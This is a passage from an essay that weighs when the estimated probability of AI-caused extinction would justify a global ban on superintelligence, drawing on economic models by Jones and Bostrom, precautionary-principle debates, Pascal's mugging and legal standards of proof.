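Few people dispute the algebra, but there is disagreement about every number in it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a ban to impose little burden, which would make C small. Their critics count the loss of the medicine and economic growth that superintelligence might bring, which can make C enormous.

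The fraction e depends on whether a ban would work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ways it might fail. Developers could carry on in secret or move to states that refuse to cooperate. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended, and the world would have had no practice with weaker systems. Signatories could also ban AI too early, conclude that the ban was pointless, and refuse to impose another when it mattered.

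Several items on his list belong under r. Countries that accuse each other of cheating might go to war. An exemption for national security would push the work into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in weapons. The apparatus needed to enforce a worldwide ban might turn totalitarian, and a temporary ban might become permanent. None of these is certain to be as bad as extinction, so a careful estimate gives them less weight. If a ban had a 10 percent chance of causing a war a tenth as bad as extinction, that war would add 1 percentage point to r. Without a ban, an AI race could also cause a war or help a small group seize power, so r should include only the risk that the ban adds.

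The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If L includes the lives of everyone who might be born in the next million years, any cost that falls only on people alive today is negligible by comparison, and C/L goes to zero. The threshold falls only to r/e, because a war or a permanent tyranny would harm future generations too. For the worldwide ban in the table, r/e is 20 percent. Counting future people therefore makes a temporary ban far easier to justify, but it does not change the argument about enforcement.

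Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think that democratic governments should not base their policy on future people in this way, because doing so would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk. They argue that governments don't need this argument, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only costs and benefits to citizens, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

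### What humanity would give up by stopping

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has made the most careful attempt to put a number on C/L. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. He asks how large that risk can be before people would be better off without the AI. The cutoff is 1 − U0/U1, where U0 is everyone's expected wellbeing without the AI and U1 is their wellbeing with it if they survive. This cutoff is c in the second formula, so it is the action threshold for a perfect ban, one that removes all of the danger and adds none.

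The result depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off, which economists measure as the curvature of utility. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but at 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times annual consumption per person, roughly the American figure, which gives a cutoff of 35 percent for a curvature just above 1, 4.9 percent for 2, and 1.9 percent for 3. Even an AI that delivered infinite consumption overnight would raise the last two cutoffs only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because wellbeing would still be capped.

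The cutoffs rise to 57, 29 and 26.5 percent if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. People soon get little benefit from extra consumption, but extra years of life are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of dying.

No real ban would be perfect, so the table compares his cutoffs with the thresholds for a ban like the third one above, which removes 40 percent of the danger and adds 8 points of its own. These thresholds use the second formula because people lose a benefit that only survivors would have had.

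| Curvature | AI raises growth: perfect ban | AI raises growth: leaky ban | AI also halves the death rate: perfect ban | AI also halves the death rate: leaky ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 66% | 57% | 82% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 29% | 60% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 24% | 26.5% | 58% |

Someone who accepts MIRI's probability of more than 90 percent should support even the leaky ban in every row of the table. At 10 percent, they should support a ban only if it is perfect, the curvature is 2 or more, and AI would not greatly extend lifespans. At the higher curvatures, the probability needed to justify a ban that leaks and adds danger is at least twice that needed for a perfect ban.

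Jones does not claim to know whether governments should shut AI down. People in his model can only accept the AI or turn it down, so they cannot delay it while making it safer. He also assumes that a society that turns the AI down never gets its benefits, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that lasts for decades. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include growth from sources other than advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

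Jones also assumes that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel the first is worse and would want lower cutoffs. When he gives the future more weight, the cutoff falls towards zero if there are no gains in lifespan, but climbs above 90 percent if there are, because each later generation would also live twice as long. So a person who cares a great deal about the future can arrive at a very low or very high cutoff, depending on whether a ban would delay longer lives or rule them out.

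The threshold may also differ from person to person. In Jones's model, poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people and would accept a larger gamble. A worldwide ban or gamble imposes the same choice on both groups.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom goes further than Jones and considers only people who already exist. He argues against comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

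His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence which did not kill them would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If medicine gained people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33 percent.

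The 97 percent figure comes from comparing building superintelligence immediately with never building it, so it is not a threshold for the treaty that MIRI wants. Suppose that a 30-year halt made superintelligence completely safe. On Bostrom's assumptions, just under half of the people alive today would live to the end of the halt. People alive today would still live longer on average with the halt than with an immediate launch if the risk of launching now were above about 51 percent. The 97 percent figure also assumes that people value their thousandth year of life as much as their next one. If they discount the future at 3 percent a year, a rate that Bostrom uses in his later models, the figure falls to 44 percent. He acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the simple model rates accepting and refusing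 equally.

His more elaborate models estimate the best time to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. Without discounting, if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth every year, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. The table shows some optimal delays from a later version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which assumes 3 percent discounting, a life twice as good after superintelligence, and gently diminishing returns to extra years.

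| Yearly cut in the risk from safety work | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 46.3 years |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |
| 50% | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |

The right-hand column is more favourable to Yudkowsky and Soares's position than the paper's reputation suggests. Someone who shares their view of the risk, and who thinks safety research reduces it by about 1 percent a year, should want a delay of nearly half a century even when considering only people alive today. Bostrom's model supports a short delay only if the risk is lower or the research faster. The model also omits all the ways he lists that a ban could go wrong, so a real delay would be worth less than the table implies.

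Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, this would be the worst time to rely on testing, because a failure would leave no chance to try again.

Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations to other work. He had earlier found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made the human future safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument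 for rushing, and calls acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances.

The paper does establish that refusing to build superintelligence would result in lost lives, and a case for a permanent ban must account for them. But few people care only about how long people now alive will live. Most parents would not accept a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, including their children, in exchange for a 10 percent chance of living for centuries, although the simple model implies that they should.

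### Many moderate measures or one ban

So far the choice has been between taking a drastic action and doing nothing. In practice a legislator can also pay for safety research, require companies to guard their models, or monitor large collections of chips.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and calculates what spending to reduce the risk is worth. He starts with the 2020 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of national income, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease that killed around 0.3 percent of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average annual income.

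His main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's national income would eliminate half of the part that can be eliminated. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If people give some weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 percent.

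Nobody knows how well spending on AI safety would work, so Jones ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including risks between zero and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of national income. In a third of the runs it was nothing, usually because the risk was tiny or the spending useless. His approximate rule for when to spend anything implies that, with the other inputs from his main case, the first dollar is worthwhile once the risk passes about a third of 1 percent. The 8.1 percent average is hard to take literally, since nobody has a plan for spending trillions of dollars a year on AI safety or has measured what the first few billion achieve. The low threshold is easier to believe, because it would still be below 2 percent if the spending were only a fifth as effective.

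The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, bases a strategy on risks of this size in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. MacAskill puts the risk that AI takes over at something like 1 to 40 percent, and has given 1 to 10 percent as his own range. A takeover need not kill everyone. He recommends "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, many of them cheap. These include ways of slowing AI down at the most dangerous stage, and he supports government monitoring of computing power. He fears that people who hear only about a ban will decide a ban can never happen and give up. He recalls a donor who could have doubled the charitable money going into AI safety, but who took "AI safety" to mean "stop AI development" and thought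 the idea was stupid.

The threshold formula shows when he is right. If governments can have the moderate package or the ban but not both, the ban is better only if what it adds is worth the extra cost and danger:

p > (extra C/L + extra r) / extra e

The safety rules from the first table cost 1 percent and remove half the danger. A much better ban than the one in that table might cost 10 percent, remove 90 percent of the danger and add 5 points of new danger. This ban has a threshold of 17 percent when compared with doing nothing. Compared with the safety rules, it removes 40 points more of the danger but costs 9 points more and adds 5 points of danger, so its threshold rises to 35 percent. The safety rules are therefore the best choice when the probability is between 2 and 35 percent, which covers nearly all of MacAskill's range. The leaky ban from the first table would never be better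 than the safety rules, since it removes less danger and costs more.

This comparison assumes that the moderate measures remove half the danger. One commenter replied to MacAskill that his easy wins would achieve nothing, and doubted that they would bring the risk below 50 percent. If the measures remove only a tenth of the danger, the ban becomes the better choice at a risk of 17.5 percent. To defend a ban against MacAskill, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to show both that the risk is high and that nothing milder would reduce it much. MacAskill says their book has not made the case for the second claim. He adds that somebody could in theory put the risk at 10 percent and still think a global moratorium is the only remedy, but that he knows nobody who does. MIRI's own treaty team comes close to that position, as it does not rest its case for a ban on near-certainty.

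The options also overlap more than the comparison implies, since chip monitoring is on MacAskill's list and is also the first thing a ban would need. In the same discussion, Bensinger said MIRI cares far more about whether governments get deeply involved and monitor computing power than about whether people put the risk at 20 to 50 percent or much higher. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed that these weaker claims matter most for decisions. He complained that the book emphasized a much stronger claim, which he thinks it fails to justify.

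### An asteroid with agreed thresholds

Astronomers have already set thresholds in advance for responding to objects that might hit the Earth. The International Asteroid Warning Network watches for these objects, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group considers how to deflect them. Both international groups were set up on the recommendation of the United Nations. They agreed that the network should warn of any object more than 10 metres across with more than a 1 percent chance of impact. The advisory group should start to plan possible missions at the same 1 percent, but only if the object is larger than 50 metres and could arrive within 50 years. Preparations on the ground should start at 10 percent for an object larger than 20 metres that could arrive within 20 years.

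In late December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, big enough to destroy a city but far too small to threaten humanity. By the end of January 2025 the chance of impact had passed 1 percent, and the network issued its warning. The advisory group discussed the asteroid at its next meeting, and astronomers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure it. On 18 February NASA put the chance of impact at 3.1 percent, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size. Within about a week, new observations had lowered the estimate to 0.004 percent.

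When the estimated chance of impact was 3 percent, nobody evacuated a city or launched a rocket, but nobody argued for doing nothing either. The warning and the extra observations cost little and could do little harm, so a low threshold was right for them. Deflecting an asteroid costs far more and could go wrong, for instance by moving the point of impact to another country, and the 1 percent threshold committed the space agencies only to planning it. The later fall in the estimate did not discredit the warning, because the thresholds had already made clear what 1 percent meant.

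A similar set of probability thresholds for AI would let people who disagree about the risk agree on what each probability would justify, with safety rules at low probabilities and airstrikes at high ones. But astronomers who computed the asteroid's orbit all got roughly the same probability of impact. Estimates of the risk from superintelligence differ, so governments would have to agree on whose to use before they could set such thresholds.

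## Acting when the probability is unreliable or tiny

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can calculate the risk of extinction from AI the way astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, and that governments should not base policy on estimates of it. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and think all of them fail.

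Forecasters can estimate a probability from a set of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

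A forecaster can also work from a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a theory like that for technical progress or for how governments will behave.

No forecaster has a track record on extinction, and even a long record on other questions would show little about their skill with rare events. Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event, while G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly there. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of forecasts, G's average is worse by something like 0.0001 points. Luck moves individual scores far more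 than that, so it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that F is better, or about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure. A forecaster could therefore overstate tiny risks enormously and still have an excellent record.

The estimates also vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and three quarters of them gave 1 percent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the same kind of speculation anyone might offer.

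They also suspect that the figures are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. This is a reasonable worry about surveys of researchers, but less so about the superforecasters, who gave such low figures. They also suspect that scoring rules raise the figures by encouraging forecasters with a wide range of estimates to report the mean of the range instead of the median. But the mean is the right figure for making a decision, as the example of the ten revolvers showed.

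### The number that a choice implies

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these probabilities are guesses, and a legislator should not treat 10 percent as a measurement. But a legislator who ignores every estimate still has to vote. Under the threshold formula, voting against the cheap safety rules makes sense only if the risk is below about 2 percent or the rules work less well than assumed. A legislator who votes against them without naming a probability is still relying on one of those conditions being true.

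Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk, and to choose policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". A commenter on the essay asks whether the uncertainty also applies to their own position, since it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would increase a danger nobody can estimate. The commenter adds that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. This is a good objection, because a government that considers only policies worth having at zero risk gives the danger no weight. Their defence is that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction, but that assigns the burden of proof without showing how large the risk is.

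Narayanan and Kapoor also have some idea of what a sensible probability would be. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. They remark that this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which would put an optimist's figure near 0.015 percent.

An unreliable estimate is a problem only when the plausible range includes the threshold. The long, leaky ban in the earlier table had a threshold of 61 or 95 percent, depending on how people count its costs. The range of 0.25 to 12 percent lies well below both, so a legislator who accepts that range can reject the ban without deciding which expert to trust. But the range includes the 2 percent threshold for the safety rules, so the legislator has to judge whose estimate is better before deciding on those.

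Another commenter argues that probabilities are useless for AI risk because there is no baseline in which people do nothing about it. We can define an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth if no one tries to stop it, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making a product. The commenter's conclusion goes too far, since a legislator only needs to compare the risk under two policies, such as the companies' present practice and a ban.

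### The precautionary principle

Some people hope to avoid the problem by using a rule that needs no probabilities. The best known is the precautionary principle, a family of rules based on the idea "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of its appeal to cases like asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by then it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

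Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, which contains the weak form of the precautionary principle, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread and produced a stronger form, under which people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established the causes. Buchak (2019) explains in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that uncertainty is no reason to hold back under the weak version and is a reason to act under the strong one.

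The weak form rules out the "no buts" standard, because a critic who says only that the case for AI risk is unproven is using uncertainty as a reason for inaction. But it doesn't require anyone to act. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) points out that a company that takes no precautions still complies as long as it doesn't use scientific uncertainty as its excuse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the weak form trivial because everybody already accepts it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, noting that opponents of regulation have often relied on the absence of proof.

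Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything. Every action carries some possible risk to health or safety, and so does every regulation, so a government that followed the principle could neither allow an activity nor restrict it. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel groups this objection with the complaint that the weak form is trivial. He calls the pair the dilemma objection, since a defender of the principle seems to have to choose between a trivial version and an incoherent one.

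### Preparing for the worst case

Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, tries to escape the dilemma by limiting the strong form to special circumstances. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is far too cautious as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is one point better, even if the worst case has a probability of only 1 percent.

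Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. People should use maximin only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. The possible outcomes must also be realistic.

The proposed ban on superintelligence does well on the condition that the probabilities be unreliable. Anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against using numerical estimates of the risk has to grant that this condition holds. Their argument therefore helps justify applying a rule that would support a ban without such estimates.

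Extinction is also unacceptable to nearly everybody, and it seems realistic enough to count. According to Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle, everyone working on the subject agrees that a threat must be a realistic possibility. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, discusses a formulation that requires a "scientifically plausible mechanism". It is difficult to call a danger unrealistic when the median AI researcher gives it a 10 percent chance, though the steps by which an AI would kill everyone are more speculative than the claim that it would be hard to control. Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can say exactly how much evidence turns an idea into a threat. Everything qualifies if the requirement is too low, but setting it too high excludes the uncertain cases that people invented the principle for.

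The ban does worse at meeting the condition that people have little to lose. Yudkowsky and Soares believe daily life would go on much as before under a ban. But for someone with a fatal illness that a superintelligence might cure, the minimum a ban guarantees is an early death, and gains above that minimum matter a great deal. The condition could still be met if extinction is so bad that no benefit could outweigh any chance of it. Anyone who accepts that, though, would have to refuse a cure for every disease if it carried a one in a billion risk of extinction, and few people would refuse it.

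Steel's slightly different list of Gardiner's conditions also requires the precaution to be certain to avert the catastrophe, and a ban is not certain to do so because the treaty might fail. The worst outcome is therefore extinction under a ban, under safety rules, or under no policy at all, so maximin gives no reason to prefer any of them. Supporters of a ban could reply that it makes extinction much less likely. That may be true, but this reply relies on probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. Steel's own objection is that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy, because hardly anyone would oppose a precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing.

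Buchak suggests a less extreme way to be cautious. Ordinary expected value weights each possible improvement by its probability. In her theory, a cautious person gives it less weight, for instance by squaring the probability. Suppose extinction is worth 0, life under a perfect ban is worth 1, and building superintelligence carries a 50 percent risk of extinction. Ordinary expected value favors building it if the good outcome is worth more than 2. A person who squares the probability would build it only if that outcome were worth more than 4. At a 10 percent risk, the two thresholds are 1.11 and 1.23, so this kind of caution makes much less difference when the risk is low.

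Buchak also argues that when we decide for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She has climate policy and future generations in mind, but a government that gambles with everyone's life is in a similar position. Her method counts the downsides of a precaution, which maximin often ignores. But it needs probabilities, so although it is a better way to handle a terrible outcome, it can't be used without estimates.

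### A catastrophe on the other side

The philosopher Neil Manson made a more general objection, which Turner and Hartzell describe. He considered a "catastrophe principle" under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires a precaution. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. An old reply is that there might be a God who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear. Similarly, someone can always imagine the precaution causing a catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence might leave humanity without the one machine that could have stopped an engineered plague, so the principle would both require the ban and forbid it.

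Steel thinks it is not enough to require a fixed amount of evidence before the precautionary principle applies, because the dangers of the precaution may meet the same standard. He proposes that precautions be proportionate, which requires them to be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

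In practice, people first decide which harm they want to prevent, then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that does not also rule out the precaution. Suppose the harm is extinction and the precaution is a ban on superintelligence. If the standard is only that somebody can describe how extinction might happen, it rules out the ban too, because somebody can describe a plague that only a superintelligence could stop. Suppose instead that many people who have studied a danger must give it at least a 5 percent chance. Superintelligence arguably meets that standard and the plague does not, so this version of the precautionary principle supports the ban without contradicting itself.

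The result depends heavily on which harm is chosen. If it is the death of hundreds of millions of people, a nuclear war over a bombed data centre also counts, so the airstrikes in MIRI's proposal may fail the test even if the rest of the treaty passes. Steel's own example of an action that the principle might be unable to justify is a preemptive war, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Efficiency makes the ban even harder to justify, because governments should monitor chips and license companies instead if that would achieve the same level of safety.

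Steel has a good answer to Manson, which is that the evidence for one possible catastrophe can be stronger than the evidence for another, and a precaution against the better-supported one can be reasonable. But this answer works only if people can compare the evidence for the two, which amounts to a rough comparison of probabilities. The precautionary principle is useful against people who want certainty or an exact figure before they act, but a legislator still has to judge how likely the danger is and how likely the remedy is to cause another one.

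### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The opposite problem arises when a stated probability is so small that only the size of the disaster makes it matter. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a minute chance of averting it can seem more important than anything else. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that a certain good, however large, is always worth less than a tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous one.

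Yudkowsky himself named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. Suppose a stranger asks you for $5,000 and promises to use magical powers to save 10^20 lives in return. You think there is one chance in a quadrillion (10^15) that he is telling the truth. The expected number of lives saved is 10^20 ÷ 10^15, or 100,000, while a good charity might save one life with the same money. Expected value therefore favours paying the stranger. If you think he is a million times less likely to be telling the truth, he can restore the same expected value by promising to save a million times as many lives.

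Almost everyone thinks you should keep the money. The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes that people treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero, with each person choosing their own cutoff. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, who suggested a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, and such men do not worry about it.

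Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff also causes problems. The chance of dying on a short car journey is well below one in a million, so someone who ignored it every time would never wear a seat belt, although the lifetime risk is substantial. Petra Kosonen notes that what a simple cutoff excludes also depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. A 1 percent chance of a crash can be divided into a million slightly different crashes, each with a negligible probability. One remedy is to ignore only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range. But Kosonen also shows that people who ignore small probabilities can accept a series of trades that leaves them certain to be worse off.

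Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain why every position on tiny probabilities is uncomfortable. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 10,000 of them the person has about one chance in 22,000 of living an unimaginably long time and will otherwise die at once. To avoid this, the person must either refuse one of the swaps, giving up an enormous gain because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

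Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that people who reject it may have to let their decisions depend on facts they cannot affect, such as how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Most people would probably rather accept some arbitrariness than pay the stranger. Philosophers have not settled the question, but a legislator considering AI usually doesn't need an answer to it.

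The problem matters for AI only when the estimated risk is very low. Thorstad's figure of 0.00002 percent is one chance in 5 million, which among 8 billion people comes to 1,600 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, removing the risk would be worth up to $16 billion. That could justify modest research spending without counting anyone unborn, but not a worldwide ban. Someone who defended a ban at those odds would have to rely on trillions of future people, and would be in much the same position as the person who pays the stranger.

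At 2 percent the expected number of deaths is 160 million, and at 20 percent it is 1.6 billion, all of them people alive today. Even 2 percent is 200 times Buffon's cutoff, and it is above the 1 percent at which astronomers issue warnings about asteroids. An action must also change the risk by more than a tiny amount, but a ban that cut the risk from 2 percent to 1.2 percent would prevent 64 million expected deaths. A single campaigner's effect on the chance of a treaty may well be tiny, as a single voter's effect on an election is. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 1 percent risk to billions of people under the heading of Pascal's wager, but they object there to the lack of any sound method behind the number, which is a fair objection to an estimate but is unrelated to Pascal's wager.

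### The problem of many alarms

A 5 percent chance of disaster is not tiny, but people often hear warnings of disasters that could be that likely. Scott Alexander observes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if a 5 to 10 percent chance justified changing everything, we would have changed everything dozens of times for disasters that never came. Some people warn that sperm counts are falling so fast that natural conception will fail within about 20 years. Others expect the death of insects to destroy the food chain, or falling birth rates to end civilisation. Few of us have studied any of these claims closely enough to be 95 percent sure it is wrong. Alexander still takes AI risk seriously and puts the probability of doom somewhere under 25 percent.

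His main example is overpopulation. Governments forcibly sterilised millions of people in response to it, and he thinks a serious worldwide response would have been orders of magnitude worse. He also gives COVID as an example of the opposite mistake. While the virus was still limited to China, it had already escaped any plausible containment, but the media kept calling the danger speculative. The United States was unprepared when the virus arrived.

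The record of past alarms is evidence about the next one. Suppose there have been forty and none came true. If each had a 10 percent chance of coming true, the chance that none would was only 1.5 percent (0.9^40). At 5 percent each, it was 13 percent. A typical past alarm therefore probably had less than a 10 percent chance of coming true, and people should start below 10 percent when they hear a new one.

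The record of past alarms is a fairly weak reference class, because a warning about bees has little in common with a warning about superintelligence. People also tend to forget alarms that led to successful action, such as the one about the ozone layer, and to stop calling something an alarm once it has come true. A correct prediction of extinction could never be added to the record, because nobody would be alive to add it. The record justifies some scepticism about a new warning, but it can't show that the evidence for that warning is bad.

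Alexander's two examples also differ in what people were asked to do. Forced sterilisation does grave and permanent harm whether or not the world is overpopulated, whereas buying masks and preparing tests in January 2020 would have cost little if the virus had died out. The probability needed to justify acting was very high in the first case and low in the second, and a government that required the same probability in both would have gone badly wrong in at least one. A rich country could afford twenty programmes that each cost a tenth of 1 percent of national income, since they would cost 2 percent in total, but no country could completely reorganise itself twenty times. The number of alarms is therefore a much stronger argument against drastic action than against moderate precautions, and Alexander thinks the world spends too little on preventing catastrophes in general.

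He appeals to practical wisdom rather than a rule for telling alarms apart. It is the virtue people exercise when they call an ambulance for blood pouring from their eyes but not for a twinge in the toe. He judges that AI deserves more concern than sperm counts, and that it is especially important to act before a superintelligence exists, because afterwards it could outwit us.

He is probably right that no formula can replace judgement here. But people can tell a twinge from an emergency because they and their doctors have seen many of both and learned how they turned out. Nobody has had that practice with extinction, the same gap that Narayanan and Kapoor found in forecasters' track records. Some of the officials who ordered sterilisations presumably thought they were responding wisely and decisively to a grave problem. A legislator who relies on practical wisdom should at least be able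 to explain what makes this alarm different. For AI, the best answer is that the danger might arrive without usable warning, whereas a fall in sperm counts would be visible for decades. That supports early preparation, but it is a weaker defence of airstrikes, which, like sterilisation, would do their harm even if the alarm was false.

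## Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. This puts the burden of proof on those who want the restriction, so they lose if neither side proves its case. The "no buts" standard also assigns a burden of proof, since it lets companies carry on if even one objection still stands.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. A legislator who puts the risk that AI will kill everyone at 10 percent has no proof that it will, but no proof that it is safe either. On the same evidence, the legislator would reject drastic action if those who raise the alarm must prove the danger, and accept it if developers must prove safety.

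### Standards of proof in court

Courts have long had to decide cases that neither side can prove for certain. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, a claimant wins on the balance of probabilities, meaning the claim is more likely true than false. This standard treats wrongly taking money from the defendant as just as bad as wrongly denying it to the claimant. American courts require stronger, "clear and convincing" evidence before they commit someone to a psychiatric hospital or end a parent's rights over a child. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, because punishing an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go.

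The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take his ratio literally, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. A ratio of three to one would lower the threshold to 75 percent, and treating the two errors as equally bad would lower it to 50 percent. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the same rule for doctors, with needless treatment in place of wrongful conviction. Judges generally avoid such numbers, so these are only illustrations.

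The law also requires stronger evidence for more severe actions. An American police officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to make an arrest, while a prosecutor needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict that person. The arrest can be justified even if the evidence at the time would not have convinced a jury. Under the "no buts" standard, chip monitoring would need as much proof as airstrikes.

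Criminal trials are also a poor model because the presumption of innocence protects a person from the state, and a guilty person who goes free can usually do only limited harm. For medicines, legislators put the burden of proof on the company, which has to show a regulator that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Some patients die while they wait for drugs that turn out to work, and legislators accept this because the alternative is to test unproven drugs on everyone.

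### A burden on those who raise the alarm

People who want to put the burden of proof on Yudkowsky and Soares often quote the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of their book in the American libertarian magazine Reason, quotes it and calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that rests on "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises.

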